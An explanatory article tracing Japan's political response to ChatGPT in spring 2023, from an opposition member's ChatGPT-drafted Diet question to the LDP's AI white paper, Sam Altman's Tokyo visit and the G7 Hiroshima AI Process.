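# Japan's Political Response to ChatGPT in Spring 2023: From a Question in the Diet to the Hiroshima AI Process

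## What happened in the Diet on 29 March 2023?

On 29 March 2023 Kazuma Nakatani, an opposition member of Japan's House of Representatives, asked Prime Minister Fumio Kishida a question about a bill on pandemic policy. Nakatani had drawn up the question with ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. After Kishida answered, Nakatani presented an answer from ChatGPT and told the prime minister that it was better than his. Kishida disagreed, and people in the committee room laughed. By late May the ruling party had published a white paper on AI, Kishida had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies, chaired by Japan, had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort on rules for advanced AI.

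The House of Representatives is the lower and more powerful house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The upper house is the House of Councillors. Kishida led the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. In 2023 the LDP and its smaller partner, Komeito, had majorities in both houses. Nakatani belonged to the Constitutional Democratic Party (CDP), then the largest opposition party, which could seldom stop a government bill. It could question ministers in committee and get their answers on the record, so the substance of those answers mattered to it.

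The answers are rarely spontaneous. Members tell the government beforehand what they will ask, a practice called advance notice of questions. Officials find out from the member's office what the member wants to know, draft an answer, clear it with their superiors and give the text to the minister. TIME, which carried Bloomberg's report of the exchange, called Diet sessions "highly orchestrated affairs" in which the prime minister and most other ministers usually read from reams of prepared paper. Drafters often look up past questions and answers, according to the Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026), a guide to a software tool for civil servants. This helps them avoid contradictions that the opposition could exploit, but it also produces a great deal of text in stock phrases, which a language model can easily imitate.

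### ChatGPT and Japan's AI rules in March 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, on 30 November 2022. On the day of the exchange, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, explained the system to a government council. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue and produce text. In *第15回『新しい資本主義実現会議』提出資料*, Matsuo (2023) told the council that the underlying technique is the transformer, which Google researchers invented in 2017. OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 in 2020 and then GPT-3.5, and tuned these models for conversation. Such models improve as developers make them larger. Users type instructions, or prompts, to have ChatGPT translate, summarise, write programs or play a role. It passed 100 million users in two months, which Matsuo described as the fastest growth of any software or app up to then.

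Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto (2023), at Osaka University, pointed out that a model like ChatGPT, trained on huge quantities of internet text, recombines what people have already written and can repeat their errors and biases. Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, reported that ChatGPT was restricted to information from before 2021 and was prone to getting facts wrong. For example, it had recently named Taro Kono, the digital minister, as prime minister of Japan.

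Japan had no general law on AI at the time. Since 2019 the government had relied on soft law, meaning strategies, principles and guidelines that guide companies without binding them. Binding legislation applied to AI mainly through older statutes on subjects such as copyright and personal data. The preference for soft law continued after ChatGPT arrived. According to the Cabinet Office record of the AI Strategy Council, an expert panel that first met on 11 May 2023, one member wanted the government to handle the new risks through soft law as far as possible, in step with other countries. The record also includes a complaint that Japanese legislation in general defines conduct in too much detail to keep up with changes in technology.

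### The bill

Nakatani's question concerned a bill, submitted by the government on 7 February 2023, to revise the pandemic special measures law, under which Japan had fought Covid-19. The Cabinet Secretariat's *「新型インフルエンザ等対策特別措置法及び内閣法の一部を改正する法律」の公布について（通知）* (2023), a notice to ministries and prefectures, sets out the changes. Under the old law, the prime minister, as head of the government's pandemic task force, could issue instructions only after declaring an emergency or the milder stage just below it. The revision let the prime minister instruct ministries and prefectural governors as soon as the task force was set up, if they had not carried out necessary measures and the disease threatened grave harm. It also created an agency for infectious disease crises inside the Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's central office.

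Local governments would also receive a new grant covering 65% of their share of pandemic costs up to a threshold of 3% of the previous year's standard tax revenue, and 85% of anything above it. Governors and mayors had a lot at stake, both in the orders they might receive from Tokyo and in the bills they would have to pay, so it made sense to ask whether the government had listened to them.

The CDP's own case against the bill was different. Hideshi Futori spoke for the party on the same day as the exchange, and in *新型インフルエンザ等対策特別措置法、内閣法の一部を改正する法律案【反対討論】* (Futori, 2023) gave three reasons for voting no, none of them about whether the government had consulted enough people. First, the new agency would muddle the chain of command, because the task force would still make the decisions while the agency merely coordinated, and the minister for Covid policy would have no authority over it. Second,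 the bill would enlarge the Cabinet Secretariat. Third, the government still owed the public a proper review of its handling of Covid-19.

The Diet passed the bill on 21 April over the CDP's opposition. In the upper house that day, Sugio (2023) again argued, in *参議院内閣委員会（新型インフル特措法）本会議反対討論*, that the agency would be more of a secretariat than a command post. According to the Cabinet Secretariat notice, the committees of both houses attached resolutions asking the government to hear local governments' views on the financial changes. The committees also asked that, if the task force had difficulty coordinating with a ministry or prefecture, the new agency fully hear that body's views before the prime minister used the new power to issue instructions.

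### The question and the two answers

Nakatani told the committee that he had asked ChatGPT what kind of questions it would put to the prime minister if it were a member of the lower house. In the version that TIME printed, the resulting question was whether Kishida thought he had listened enough to local governments and health-care workers about the bill, and how they were responding to it.

The prompt, as reported, mentions neither a bill nor a pandemic, but the question is about a bill that the government had submitted seven weeks earlier, well after ChatGPT's training data ended. Nakatani must have supplied the subject, either in further prompts or by editing ChatGPT's output. TIME's statement that Nakatani used ChatGPT's responses "to form questions" is consistent with editing. The press reports do not describe the steps between the prompt and the question, so it is safest to treat the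 question as joint work.

Kishida replied from a text that officials had helped to prepare. Nakatani then read out ChatGPT's answer for comparison, according to The Japan News' *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023). The English quotations are press translations and vary slightly. Sim gives the fullest version of both answers, which the table below breaks into parts.

| | Kishida | ChatGPT |
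|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The government is revising the bill "to sufficiently respond to the opinions and requests" of the bodies below | The government is "working to sufficiently reflect the opinions" of the groups below |
| Local government | National Governors' Association; National Association of Mayors | "local governments" |
| Health care | Japan Medical Association; Japan Hospital Association; Japanese Nursing Association | "healthcare professionals" |
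| How they were responding to the bill | Nothing in the quoted words | Nothing in the quoted words |

Nakatani said ChatGPT's answer was "more sincere and focused" than the prime minister's. Kishida countered that his own was more specific because it named the people involved. This remark drew the laughter, according to Science Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Debuts in Japanese Parliament Amidst Tech Giants' Call* (2023), which summarised Japanese and Singaporean reports. Kishida added that AI, if properly used, could help officials use more information efficiently. Three years later, a minister announced that the government would use AI to help draft Diet answers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*.

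Kishida was right about specificity. He named five organisations that a reporter could have called to check whether the government had met their requests, while ChatGPT's answer named no one to call. Without those names, Kishida's answer is almost the same as ChatGPT's, and some of the coverage left them out. Science Times and Tokyo Weekender both quoted him as responding to the opinions and requests "(of involved parties)". Tokyo Weekender's columnist then found the two answers "boring and similar", which is a fair description of the shortened text but rather unfair to the full one.

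The columnist's broader complaint, that neither answer offers much insight into how the government works, is better supported. Kishida's list shows who was heard, but not what the governors asked for or which requests the government turned down. The quoted words also don't address the second half of the question, about how these groups were responding to the bill, though Kishida may have covered it in his other comments, which the press did not quote.

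ChatGPT probably named nobody because it had no source for the names. A language model writes whatever is likely to follow from its prompt, given the patterns in its training text. ChatGPT's training text predated the bill and any consultations on it, so it lacked the names unless Nakatani pasted in documents about them. Kishida had the advantage of officials who had the files. ChatGPT could still produce the form of a ministerial answer, since an assurance that the government is sufficiently reflecting opinions fits almost any bill. This explanation is an inference, because the press reports do not include the prompt that Nakatani used for the answer. He may have fed in part of the bill, but that would probably not have helped, because a bill sets out legal changes and does not normally list who was consulted. ChatGPT could have mentioned the Japan Medical Association anyway, since it has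 a long history and appears often in print, but that would have been a guess. The vague answer was arguably better from a system that could get the prime minister's name wrong.

This was a weak experiment. It compared one answer from each side to a single question, and the judge was a politician with an interest in the result who could have discarded any ChatGPT answer he did not like. It still supports the limited conclusion that the central sentence of a Diet answer can be so formulaic that a system with no information about the bill can write a passable one.

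The exchange offers almost no evidence on whether a model could hold a government to account. That requires finding the weak point of a bill and pressing again when the minister evades it. ChatGPT's question was easy to answer with a yes, and Kishida's officials wrote that answer. The CDP could have drawn a harder question from Futori's speech. A member could have asked Kishida whether his task force or his new agency would give the orders in the next pandemic, which an assurance about listening to opinions would not have answered.

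### Did Kishida know, and was it a first?

It is unclear whether Kishida knew that his opponent had generated the questions with ChatGPT. The Star's *Writer, adviser, poet, bot*, a story from the news agency AFP, states that he did not, but gives no source. TIME stresses that members submit their questions in advance and that Kishida had a prepared text, so he almost certainly knew the substance of the question beforehand. Both accounts can be true, because advance notice need not reveal who or what wrote a question. Officials could have drafted the reply about the governors and the doctors without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Kishida's remark about AI helping administrative officials sounds a little like something an official would draft, which would suggest some warning, but this is weak evidence.

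According to Science Times, Nakatani himself told the committee that nobody had used AI to question a prime minister in deliberations before. The outlet called it an "apparent" first for Japan, and TIME wrote of ChatGPT's debut in Japanese parliamentary deliberations. Neither mentions checking the Diet's records. The claim is plausible because ChatGPT had been available for only four months, but a member who had used it earlier would have had no duty to say so. Based on the reporting, this was the first acknowledged use in the Diet. Politicians elsewhere had already used ChatGPT in their work. The Star notes that Barry Finegold, a state politician in Massachusetts, announced in January that his team had used it to draft a bill. In Washington, Congresswoman Nancy Mace gave a five-minute speech on the uses and harms of AI, then revealed that ChatGPT had written all of it.

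### The same week

Many readers abroad read about the exchange alongside a more alarming story, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that was in the news that Wednesday. The institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of new technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. TIME counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. TIME and Science Times each covered the letter and the Diet exchange in a single article. Nothing suggests that Nakatani was responding to the letter.

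The subject was already familiar inside the Japanese government. The council that received Matsuo's paper on 29 March deals with Kishida's economic programme, the "new form of capitalism". Matsuo reminded its members that he had introduced large language models to them on 8 March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT was released. The new paper was more urgent. It described Microsoft's investment of about a trillion yen in OpenAI, an emergency declaration at Google, and large technology companies that had gone into "combat mode" within a few months.

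Taro Yamada, a member of the House of Councillors from the ruling LDP, asked the Diet's more searching questions about AI that day, in a special committee on regional revitalisation and digital society. His *地デジ特 質疑 ダイジェスト* (2023) lists six questions. Several concern Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018 so that developers could train AI on copyrighted works. The article has an exception for uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and Yamada asked what that exception covered. He also asked whether someone who generates a work with AI can register as its author, and whether the National Diet Library must collect books written by AI. Last, he asked for a permanent government office to handle AI policy as a whole.

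An official of the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave him a definite answer, according to a later digest from Taro Yamada (2024). The exception depends on whether the use competes with the work in its market or blocks a future market for it. If someone copies a database that its owner sells for data analysis and uses it to train an AI, the exception applies and Article 30-4 does not protect the copying. The courts would decide other cases individually, which Yamada thought a serious risk for AI policy. These answers were also prepared, and came from the same kind of official who drafted Kishida's. They were more specific largely because the questions named an article and a clause, which left less room for a general assurance.

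Yamada raised the subject with Kishida five days later, on 3 April, in another committee. The prime minister acknowledged that there were unresolved issues between AI and copyright that the government had yet to sort out, according to a further digest by Taro Yamada (2024). By then Yamada's party, the Liberal Democratic Party, had drafted a much longer text on AI, the strategy white paper *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023). The draft is dated 30 March, the day after Nakatani's question, and comes from a project team that the party had set up on 3 February.

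## What did the LDP's AI white paper propose, and what did Sam Altman's visit add?

Nakatani's question did not cause the white paper. The project team held its last hearing on 23 March, six days before he spoke, and its draft of 30 March is 19 pages long, with footnotes and three annexes, which is too much to write overnight. The draft never mentions Nakatani. It does propose that officials use AI to draft Diet answers, and someone could have added that on the evening of 29 March. But the proposal is in a list of routine office tasks, alongside taking minutes and checking application forms, and nothing marks it as a late addition.

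### How the party wrote it

Masaaki Taira chaired the team, and Akihisa Shiozaki was its secretary general, according to WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki* (2023), a conference biography. Both were members of the House of Representatives. Shiozaki had been a lawyer for companies in crisis and had advised the prime minister's office in 2006 and 2007. The McCain Institute's biography, *Akihisa Shiozaki*, calls him the lead author of the white paper. The draft names no lead author, but it credits a working group of outside experts with a great deal of help with the writing.

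An annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's draft lists seven hearings.

| Date (2023) | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe, lawyer |
| 17 February | Japan's strategy | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University |
| 22 February | Regulation | An association for AI contract-review technology; Digital Agency |
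| 3 March | Progress, problems, risk and governance | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koiti Hasida, University of Tokyo |
| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

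Nobody on this list represented artists, teachers or trade unions, although the team later made recommendations about copyright, schools and retraining. The working group consisted of four lawyers and a consultant from McKinsey. Matsuo, Kitano and Jun Okada, one of the lawyers, soon became members of the government's AI Strategy Council, which was probably the most direct way the party's thinking reached the government.

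The draft's cover is marked "strictly confidential", but the party published it at once, as Sanbe (2023) announced on 30 March in *AI White Paper*, a notice on his law firm's website. The final summary is dated April 2023, and its recommendations match the draft's almost word for word. The clearest change is that the draft's call for more data in Japanese to correct "language bias" became a call for more data related to Japan to correct "data bias". The LDP's policy council approved the paper, which made it party policy, and the team handed it to Kishida on 9 May, according to the party news item and the post by Taira that nishio (2023) reproduced in translation in *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*.

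### What it proposed

The team started from the premise that ChatGPT had upset the assumptions behind Japan's AI policy. Matsuo had told the members that AI could affect nearly all white-collar work. Kitano had compared the change to the inventions of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. ChatGPT was built on large language models, a kind of foundation model. Developers train foundation models on large amounts of general data and then adapt them to many tasks. The models' performance depends heavily on the amount of data and computing power used, so the team expected the richest developers to extend their lead.

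Japan came 29th of 63 countries in the 2022 digital competitiveness ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, and last on some measures, including the use of data. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44% of American ones. Japan accounted for 1.5% of the papers submitted to CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, compared with 45% for China and 21% for the United States. Later in the white paper, the team nonetheless names image recognition as a field in which Japanese companies have competitive technology. The team also cited an American plan to put $2.6 billion into computing power and data for AI, and a British plan to put £900 million into supercomputing, partly for a British language model.

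The Japanese government had adopted or updated an AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter in a general innovation strategy. The team therefore called for a new national AI strategy and a designated body at the centre of government to lead AI policy. Yamada had asked for much the same in the Diet on 29 March.

The white paper recommended that companies and researchers gain experience by building on foreign models or working with their developers, rather than calling for a crash programme to build a Japanese ChatGPT. Most of the experts the team consulted thought that Japan could not easily produce a competitive foundation model in the short term with domestic resources alone. The paper also said the state should keep funding the basic skills needed to build such models at home. Shiozaki explained the policy at a conference that summer, which CNET Japan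 covered under a headline that nishio translated in *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*. The Yamato was the enormous battleship that Japan lost in 1945, so the phrase presumably rules out a single, hugely expensive national model.

At the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council, one member made a serious argument for putting more weight on domestic models. The member said that people understand much about the technology only once they develop it themselves, and that safety standards written by people who could only observe a foreign black box might hold back technology and business. According to the Cabinet Office record, the member wanted Japan to build at least one model on the scale of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The white paper leaves room for this but sets no target for size or date.

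The team also worried about how foreign models represented Japan. Image generators trained on too little Japanese material often failed to produce the picture a user wanted, which the Liberal Democratic Party's summary illustrates with an image made from the prompt "Shrines of Japan". The team wanted the government to create a large collection of Japanese text, archive public data in a form that models can use, and supply data about Japan to developers at home and abroad, which would help companies like OpenAI.

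Computing power was the most expensive problem. According to the draft, foundation models improve dramatically once training reaches between 10²² and 10²⁴ "Training FLOPS", a figure garbled in the party's English version. This is the total number of calculations in a training run, not a speed. A machine doing a million billion calculations a second would need about four months to reach the lower number and about 32 years to reach the upper one. Few Japanese companies or universities could afford this alone, so the team proposed that the state expand computing facilities for them to share, modelled on an existing AI cloud at a national research institute, and asked for more support for chip design.

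The team wanted the government to be an early user of AI, with ministries immediately starting several pilot projects chosen to show results quickly. Besides Diet answers, the suggested uses included helping to draft laws, analyse statistics and answer the public's questions about regulations. For schools, the team asked for guidelines as soon as possible on whether pupils may use large language models, and for a definite place for AI literacy in the curriculum. The government acted quickly on the guidelines. In the first week of April, the chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, announced that the education ministry would draft guidelines on ChatGPT.

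A year later, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) called the first white paper the "big bang" of AI in Japan and said most of its recommendations had been achieved or were under way. The team was judging its own work, and many of the recommendations were to "study", "promote" or "support" something, which makes them easy to count as under way.

### Where it wanted law

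The LDP's AI white paper was only partly permissive, though reports from 2023 often describe Japan as simply permissive. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Visits Japan As Its Government Embraces ChatGPT* (2023), for example, contrasts a government unusually keen to adopt AI with the many Western nations looking to restrict it.

The team doubted that Japan could keep relying on soft law. AI products increasingly crossed borders, the leading foundation models came mainly from Western companies, and security risks such as military use were growing. The team argued that under these conditions, the risks of deliberately choosing a completely different framework from Europe and America would at some point outweigh the benefits. A wide gap between the frameworks could also isolate Japan's AI market.

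It then named three areas in which the government should study countermeasures, including legislation:

- **Serious violations of human rights.** The wider category in the draft also covers harm to health and safety. Its examples include crime, the exploitation of children and disabled people, state surveillance and invasion of privacy.
- **National security.** The examples include military use, cyberattacks, disinformation, leaks of data and technology abroad, and foreign AI products with hidden spying functions.
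- **Interference in democracy.** The team had in mind foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and floods of AI-written comments on bills.

The white paper calls for "concrete study", informed by the rules that the EU, the United States, China and others were considering. It contains no draft bill and proposes no regulator, penalty or deadline. It also urges the government to use Japan's G7 chairmanship that year to take an active part in making international rules.

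The same chapter also proposes loosening regulation, through faster exemptions for new businesses and the removal of old rules that require paper documents or in-person inspection. On copyright, where Yamada had pressed officials about the limits of the law, the team suggested guidelines, arguing that legislation alone cannot keep up with a technology that changes this fast.

The LDP's 2023 white paper can be described as permissive for the time being, with an explicit warning that this would probably have to change. The warning was partly commercial, since a country that sells into Europe and America benefits from compatible rules. BSA (2023), a software lobby group, praised the LDP team on 5 May for encouraging the government to speed up the use of AI. Official policy in 2023 still put voluntary efforts by businesses first, and the ruling party began to consider legislation only in early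 2024, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*. Mok and Tong (2025), in *Japan's Pragmatic Model for AI Governance*, describe Japan's approach as a hybrid of a European pro-regulation regime and an American-led technology industry. That is too strong for the white paper, because the LDP team was only asking its government to look at the rules the EU was drafting for four levels of risk.

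### Altman in Tokyo

Altman met Kishida on 10 April, eleven days after the date on the draft. The visit was his first trip abroad since ChatGPT's launch. On 30 March he had announced a tour of 17 cities, including Tokyo, for May and June, so the April visit was in addition to that tour. The foreign press had not reported how the visit came about, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Father of ChatGPT' who met Japanese Prime Minister Kishida*.

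Joichi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab who had spoken to Taira's team on 3 March, is a plausible go-between. *CHATGPT COMPATIBLE WITH JAPANESE MINDSET* (Sakurai, 2023), a magazine column based on conversations with Ito, reports that he introduced Altman to Kishida. That does not establish that Ito arranged the trip, and Sakurai does not explain who invited whom.

The visit was well timed for OpenAI, as Italy had blocked ChatGPT on 31 March over its handling of personal data and authorities in several other countries were looking into similar concerns. Matsuno told reporters that Kishida and Altman discussed advances in AI, its potential benefits and its risks, including those to privacy and copyright, according to *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Arab News. Altman said they discussed "the upsides of this technology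 and how to mitigate the downsides".

Matsuno also said the government would look into using AI to reduce civil servants' workload once it had worked out how to handle confidential information and prevent leaks. Aaj English TV's *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* shows that he announced this shortly before the meeting, so it was not a concession Altman obtained there. Taro Kono, the digital minister, had been more cautious the previous Friday. He hoped AI would greatly improve the way officials work, but thought it would be difficult to introduce ChatGPT in government offices soon because it produced falsehoods.

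The agriculture ministry avoided the first problem. It planned to use ChatGPT to simplify and update online manuals for subsidy applications, and for security reasons gave it only public information, according to The Decoder's *Japanese government tests ChatGPT for website updates* (2023). The article, published on 19 April, nine days after Altman's visit, described this as the first such test in central government.

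Altman then met a group of LDP lawmakers at party headquarters. Portal Político's *Gobierno nipón estudia aplicar la IA ChatGPT* reported that he told them Japan had more than a million daily ChatGPT users and could help set the global agenda for regulating the technology. The user figure came from OpenAI and, if correct, amounted to slightly under 1% of the population, a large share for a product less than five months old. Neither Portal Político nor Arab News lists any detailed proposals to the lawmakers. Altman told reporters, "We'll be back soon," according to the Taipei Times. He said OpenAI was considering opening an office in Japan and expanding its Japanese-language services, and hoped to improve its models for Japanese language and culture.

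All of this made commercial sense, because Japan was a big market and its government was discussing how to use ChatGPT at a time when European regulators were considering whether to allow it. Altman returned to Tokyo in June as part of a longer tour. *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, described the tour as an attempt to capitalise on interest in generative AI and influence its regulation. When Altman said he hoped Japan would help write the rules, he was also speaking as a supplier who would be subject to them.

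There is no sign that Altman changed the white paper. By 30 March the team had already recommended building on foreign models, supplying data to their developers and starting pilots in government, and the final summary repeats these points. If a company shaped the paper, it more likely did so through the hearings. The Japanese subsidiary of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had briefed the team on ChatGPT on 17 March. Altman mostly added publicity, a personal contact with Kishida and the prospect of better service in Japanese, a need the team had identified without him.

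### The Tokyo office and after

About a year after Altman's visit, OpenAI had done most of what he had talked about in Tokyo. It opened an office there in April 2024, adding to its offices in the United States, Britain and Ireland. It also released a version of GPT-4 tuned for Japanese, which it said ran up to three times faster than GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's announcement named Daikin, Rakuten and Toyota Connected as customers. The city of Yokosuka had given almost all its employees access to ChatGPT, and 80% of them reported being more productive. This is weak evidence of a real gain, because the employees were judging their own productivity and OpenAI was advertising its product.

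OpenAI received a warm welcome in Japan but still had to follow Japanese law. In mid-2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned the company about how it collected data, according to CoinGeek's *OpenAI opens office in Japan amid heightened scrutiny from EU regulators*.

OpenAI's contacts with the Japanese government continued under later prime ministers. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba met Altman and Masayoshi Son, the head of the technology investor SoftBank, on 3 February 2025, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Meeting with Mr. SON Masayoshi and Mr. Sam Altman* (2025). SoftBank and OpenAI formed a joint venture to sell AI systems to Japanese companies. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a collaboration with the Digital Agency, which would offer government employees Gennai, a tool that uses OpenAI's technology. By June 2026, the government was extending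 Gennai to 180,000 employees, according to a draft AI plan from the Cabinet Office.

OpenAI also began advising Japan on policy. Its *Japan Economic Blueprint*, released in October 2025, recommends heavy investment in data centres and the green power grid, along with AI education for people of all ages. OpenAI, which sells AI services, would profit from both. But the LDP team had already asked for more computing power and more AI education in March 2023, before Altman came to Tokyo.

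The government has since decided to prioritise home-grown AI to avoid relying too much on American and Chinese models, according to Digital Watch's *Japan pushes domestic AI to boost national security*. An announcement in May 2026 illustrates the concern. After a meeting at OpenAI's headquarters, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that the company would give certain Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in coordination with the US government, according to Mondo Visione's *OpenAI* (2026). Katayama welcomed this as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, but it also meant that these institutions depended on an American company, and to some extent on the US government, for one of their defences.

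## How did Japan come to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, and what became of it?

The LDP team's advice to use the G7 chairmanship to help write international AI rules had a precedent. In 2016, when Japan had last chaired the group, it proposed draft guidelines for AI research at a meeting of ministers in Takamatsu. The discussion helped lead to the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019.

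Researchers at the University of Tokyo cited this precedent in the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (March 2023). They wanted the G7 to base its work on human rights and democratic values, and to respect the laws and customs of each place where people use AI. They also recommended four kinds of joint action: international standards, research on how people and AI work together, education about AI, and support for forums where governments, companies and citizens could share knowledge and plan quickly. An addendum on generative AI, which produces text or images, covered copyright, wrong answers and the danger that models trained on other models' output would entrench errors.

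The proposal for forums is the closest to what the G7 set up in May, but the similarity does not prove influence. There was at least a personal link through Arisa Ema, an associate professor at the institute who became one of the eight members of the government's AI Strategy Council.

### From Takasaki to Hiroshima

The government first formed an AI Strategy Team of officials from the ministries concerned and scheduled its opening meeting for 24 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, which relied on the Yomiuri newspaper. Hideki Murai, a special adviser to Kishida, led the team. On 29 April, the G7's digital ministers gathered in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo.

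Every minister there talked about AI, according to a Yomiuri report carried by Asia News Network (2023). Drafts the newspaper had obtained in mid-April committed the G7 to aim for consistent AI rules. The European side strongly resisted, apparently fearing that Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, would hold back the EU's own plans. The ministers also dropped a phrase about evaluating AI models under common standards. At Japan's initiative, they settled on "interoperability" between national frameworks, which may differ but should fit together so that a company could, for example, reuse a risk assessment from one country in another.

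In their G7 declaration (2023), the ministers agreed that AI rules should be "risk-based and forward-looking" and should preserve an open environment for developing the technology. They also accepted that policy instruments could vary among members, so the declaration was compatible with the AI law the EU was drafting but did not require the United States to draft one. The ministers planned further G7 talks on generative AI and listed possible topics.

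On 9 May, the day the LDP team gave him its white paper, Kishida met informally with AI experts. One of them, 32-year-old Takahiro Anno, spoke in Kishida's voice using a program that could imitate him after two hours of training, Sim reported. Two days later, at the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council, Kishida named deepfakes as one of AI's risks.

That meeting lasted 40 minutes. According to the AI Strategy Council's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), one member thought a simple choice between hard and soft law was becoming unproductive. The member argued that reasonable regulation of serious risks to human rights, national security and democracy could even help companies by making the rules more predictable. The LDP team had suggested studying legislation in the same three areas. The speakers are not named in the minutes, but Jun Okada, a lawyer who had helped with the white paper, is an obvious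 candidate for this one. Another member complained that Japan was barely visible at the international meetings where experts exchanged the latest information.

Kishida told the council that Japan, as chair of the G7, had to show leadership in building a common understanding and making rules. In a written statement, the communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, promised to quickly set up the talks agreed at Takasaki and to lead them. On 15 May, Kishida told reporters that he wanted to drive a "Hiroshima AI Process".

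The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. In their communiqué, dated 20 May, they told their ministers to establish the process through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body, and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested topics such as governance, protecting intellectual property rights, transparency, responding to foreign information manipulation, including disinformation, and responsible use of the technology.

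This is almost exactly the list from Takasaki. In October, Kishida told an audience in Kyoto that he had proposed the process at the summit and that the other leaders had agreed (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023). He may well have, but the ministers had already planned the talks three weeks before the summit. The summit added a name, a deadline and the leaders' authority. The leaders also wanted work on AI standards to be "respectful of legally binding frameworks", a phrase missing from the ministers' passage on AI. The phrase seems meant to protect the EU's draft law.

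### Why Japan could lead

As chair of the G7, Japan controlled the agenda, and its position on regulation made it an acceptable broker between the EU and the United States. The EU was moving towards binding law. In the United States, Vice-President Kamala Harris had met leading AI companies in May and urged them to protect the public from AI's dangers, but Congress had passed no general AI law. Japan had no such law either, and unlike the United States it had no dominant AI companies to protect.

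According to CSIS, one reason for Japan's interest in interoperability was its limited power to set standards. Its companies were not dominant enough to do so, as American ones could, and it could not drive global standardisation as the EU could. Agreement on a few core principles was therefore a realistic goal, and it left Japan free to regulate lightly at home. CSIS adds that Japan, as the only Asian member of the G7, was well placed to allay suspicions that the rules had a Western bias.

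The G7 as a whole also wanted to take the lead in making rules while China and others were rapidly developing generative AI, according to a short explainer by the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute.

Some people in the Japanese government saw other countries' regulation as an opportunity. A government source told the Asahi newspaper that Japan was the tortoise and the countries ahead in AI research were the hares, and that "the tortoise is overtaking the hares as they are resting, due to regulations." This was a poor description of May 2023. The leaders were American companies that no AI law was holding back, Italy had lifted its order against ChatGPT, and the EU's law was still a draft in the European Parliament. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the diplomacy in Hiroshima, because a country that gains from its rivals' rules has little reason to help those rules work together. The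 diplomacy makes more sense if Japan mainly wanted to keep foreign rules from forcing stricter ones on it.

The AI Strategy Council's experts took risk more seriously than the source did. Their paper of 26 May, published in English as the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, covered seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- easier and more sophisticated crime
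- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- misuse of AI in schools, for instance for homework
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The experts wanted "guardrails", mainly so that people would feel safe enough to develop and use AI. They thought the government should start with existing law. In the full Japanese text, for example, they pointed to the criminal code's provisions on fraud for AI-assisted scams, and on defamation and obstruction of business for fake news. In their view, the government should consider new measures only where existing law fell short, and after looking at what other countries were doing.

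The experts also warned of the risks of not using AI. They feared that Japan could lose technical understanding, as one member had said on 11 May, that its digital trade deficit, already about four trillion yen, could grow, and that foreign suppliers might cut off their services. More hopefully, they counted Doraemon and Astro Boy, the friendly robots of Japanese comics, among the nation's intangible assets.

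### The code and the reports

The G7 met its deadline. On 7 September 2023 the digital ministers endorsed an OECD survey of the risks and opportunities of generative AI (G7 statement, 2023). On 30 October the leaders issued guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In December the G7 completed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which added principles for everyone involved with AI, including users, and plans for joint projects.

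CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* summarises the code's eleven actions. Developers should identify and reduce risks before they release a system and watch for weaknesses afterwards. They should publish reports on their systems, share information with one another, adopt risk management policies and protect their systems from theft and attack. They should also help people recognise AI-made content, for example through watermarks, and safeguard the data that goes into their models. The remaining actions concern safety research, technical standards and the use of AI on global problems.

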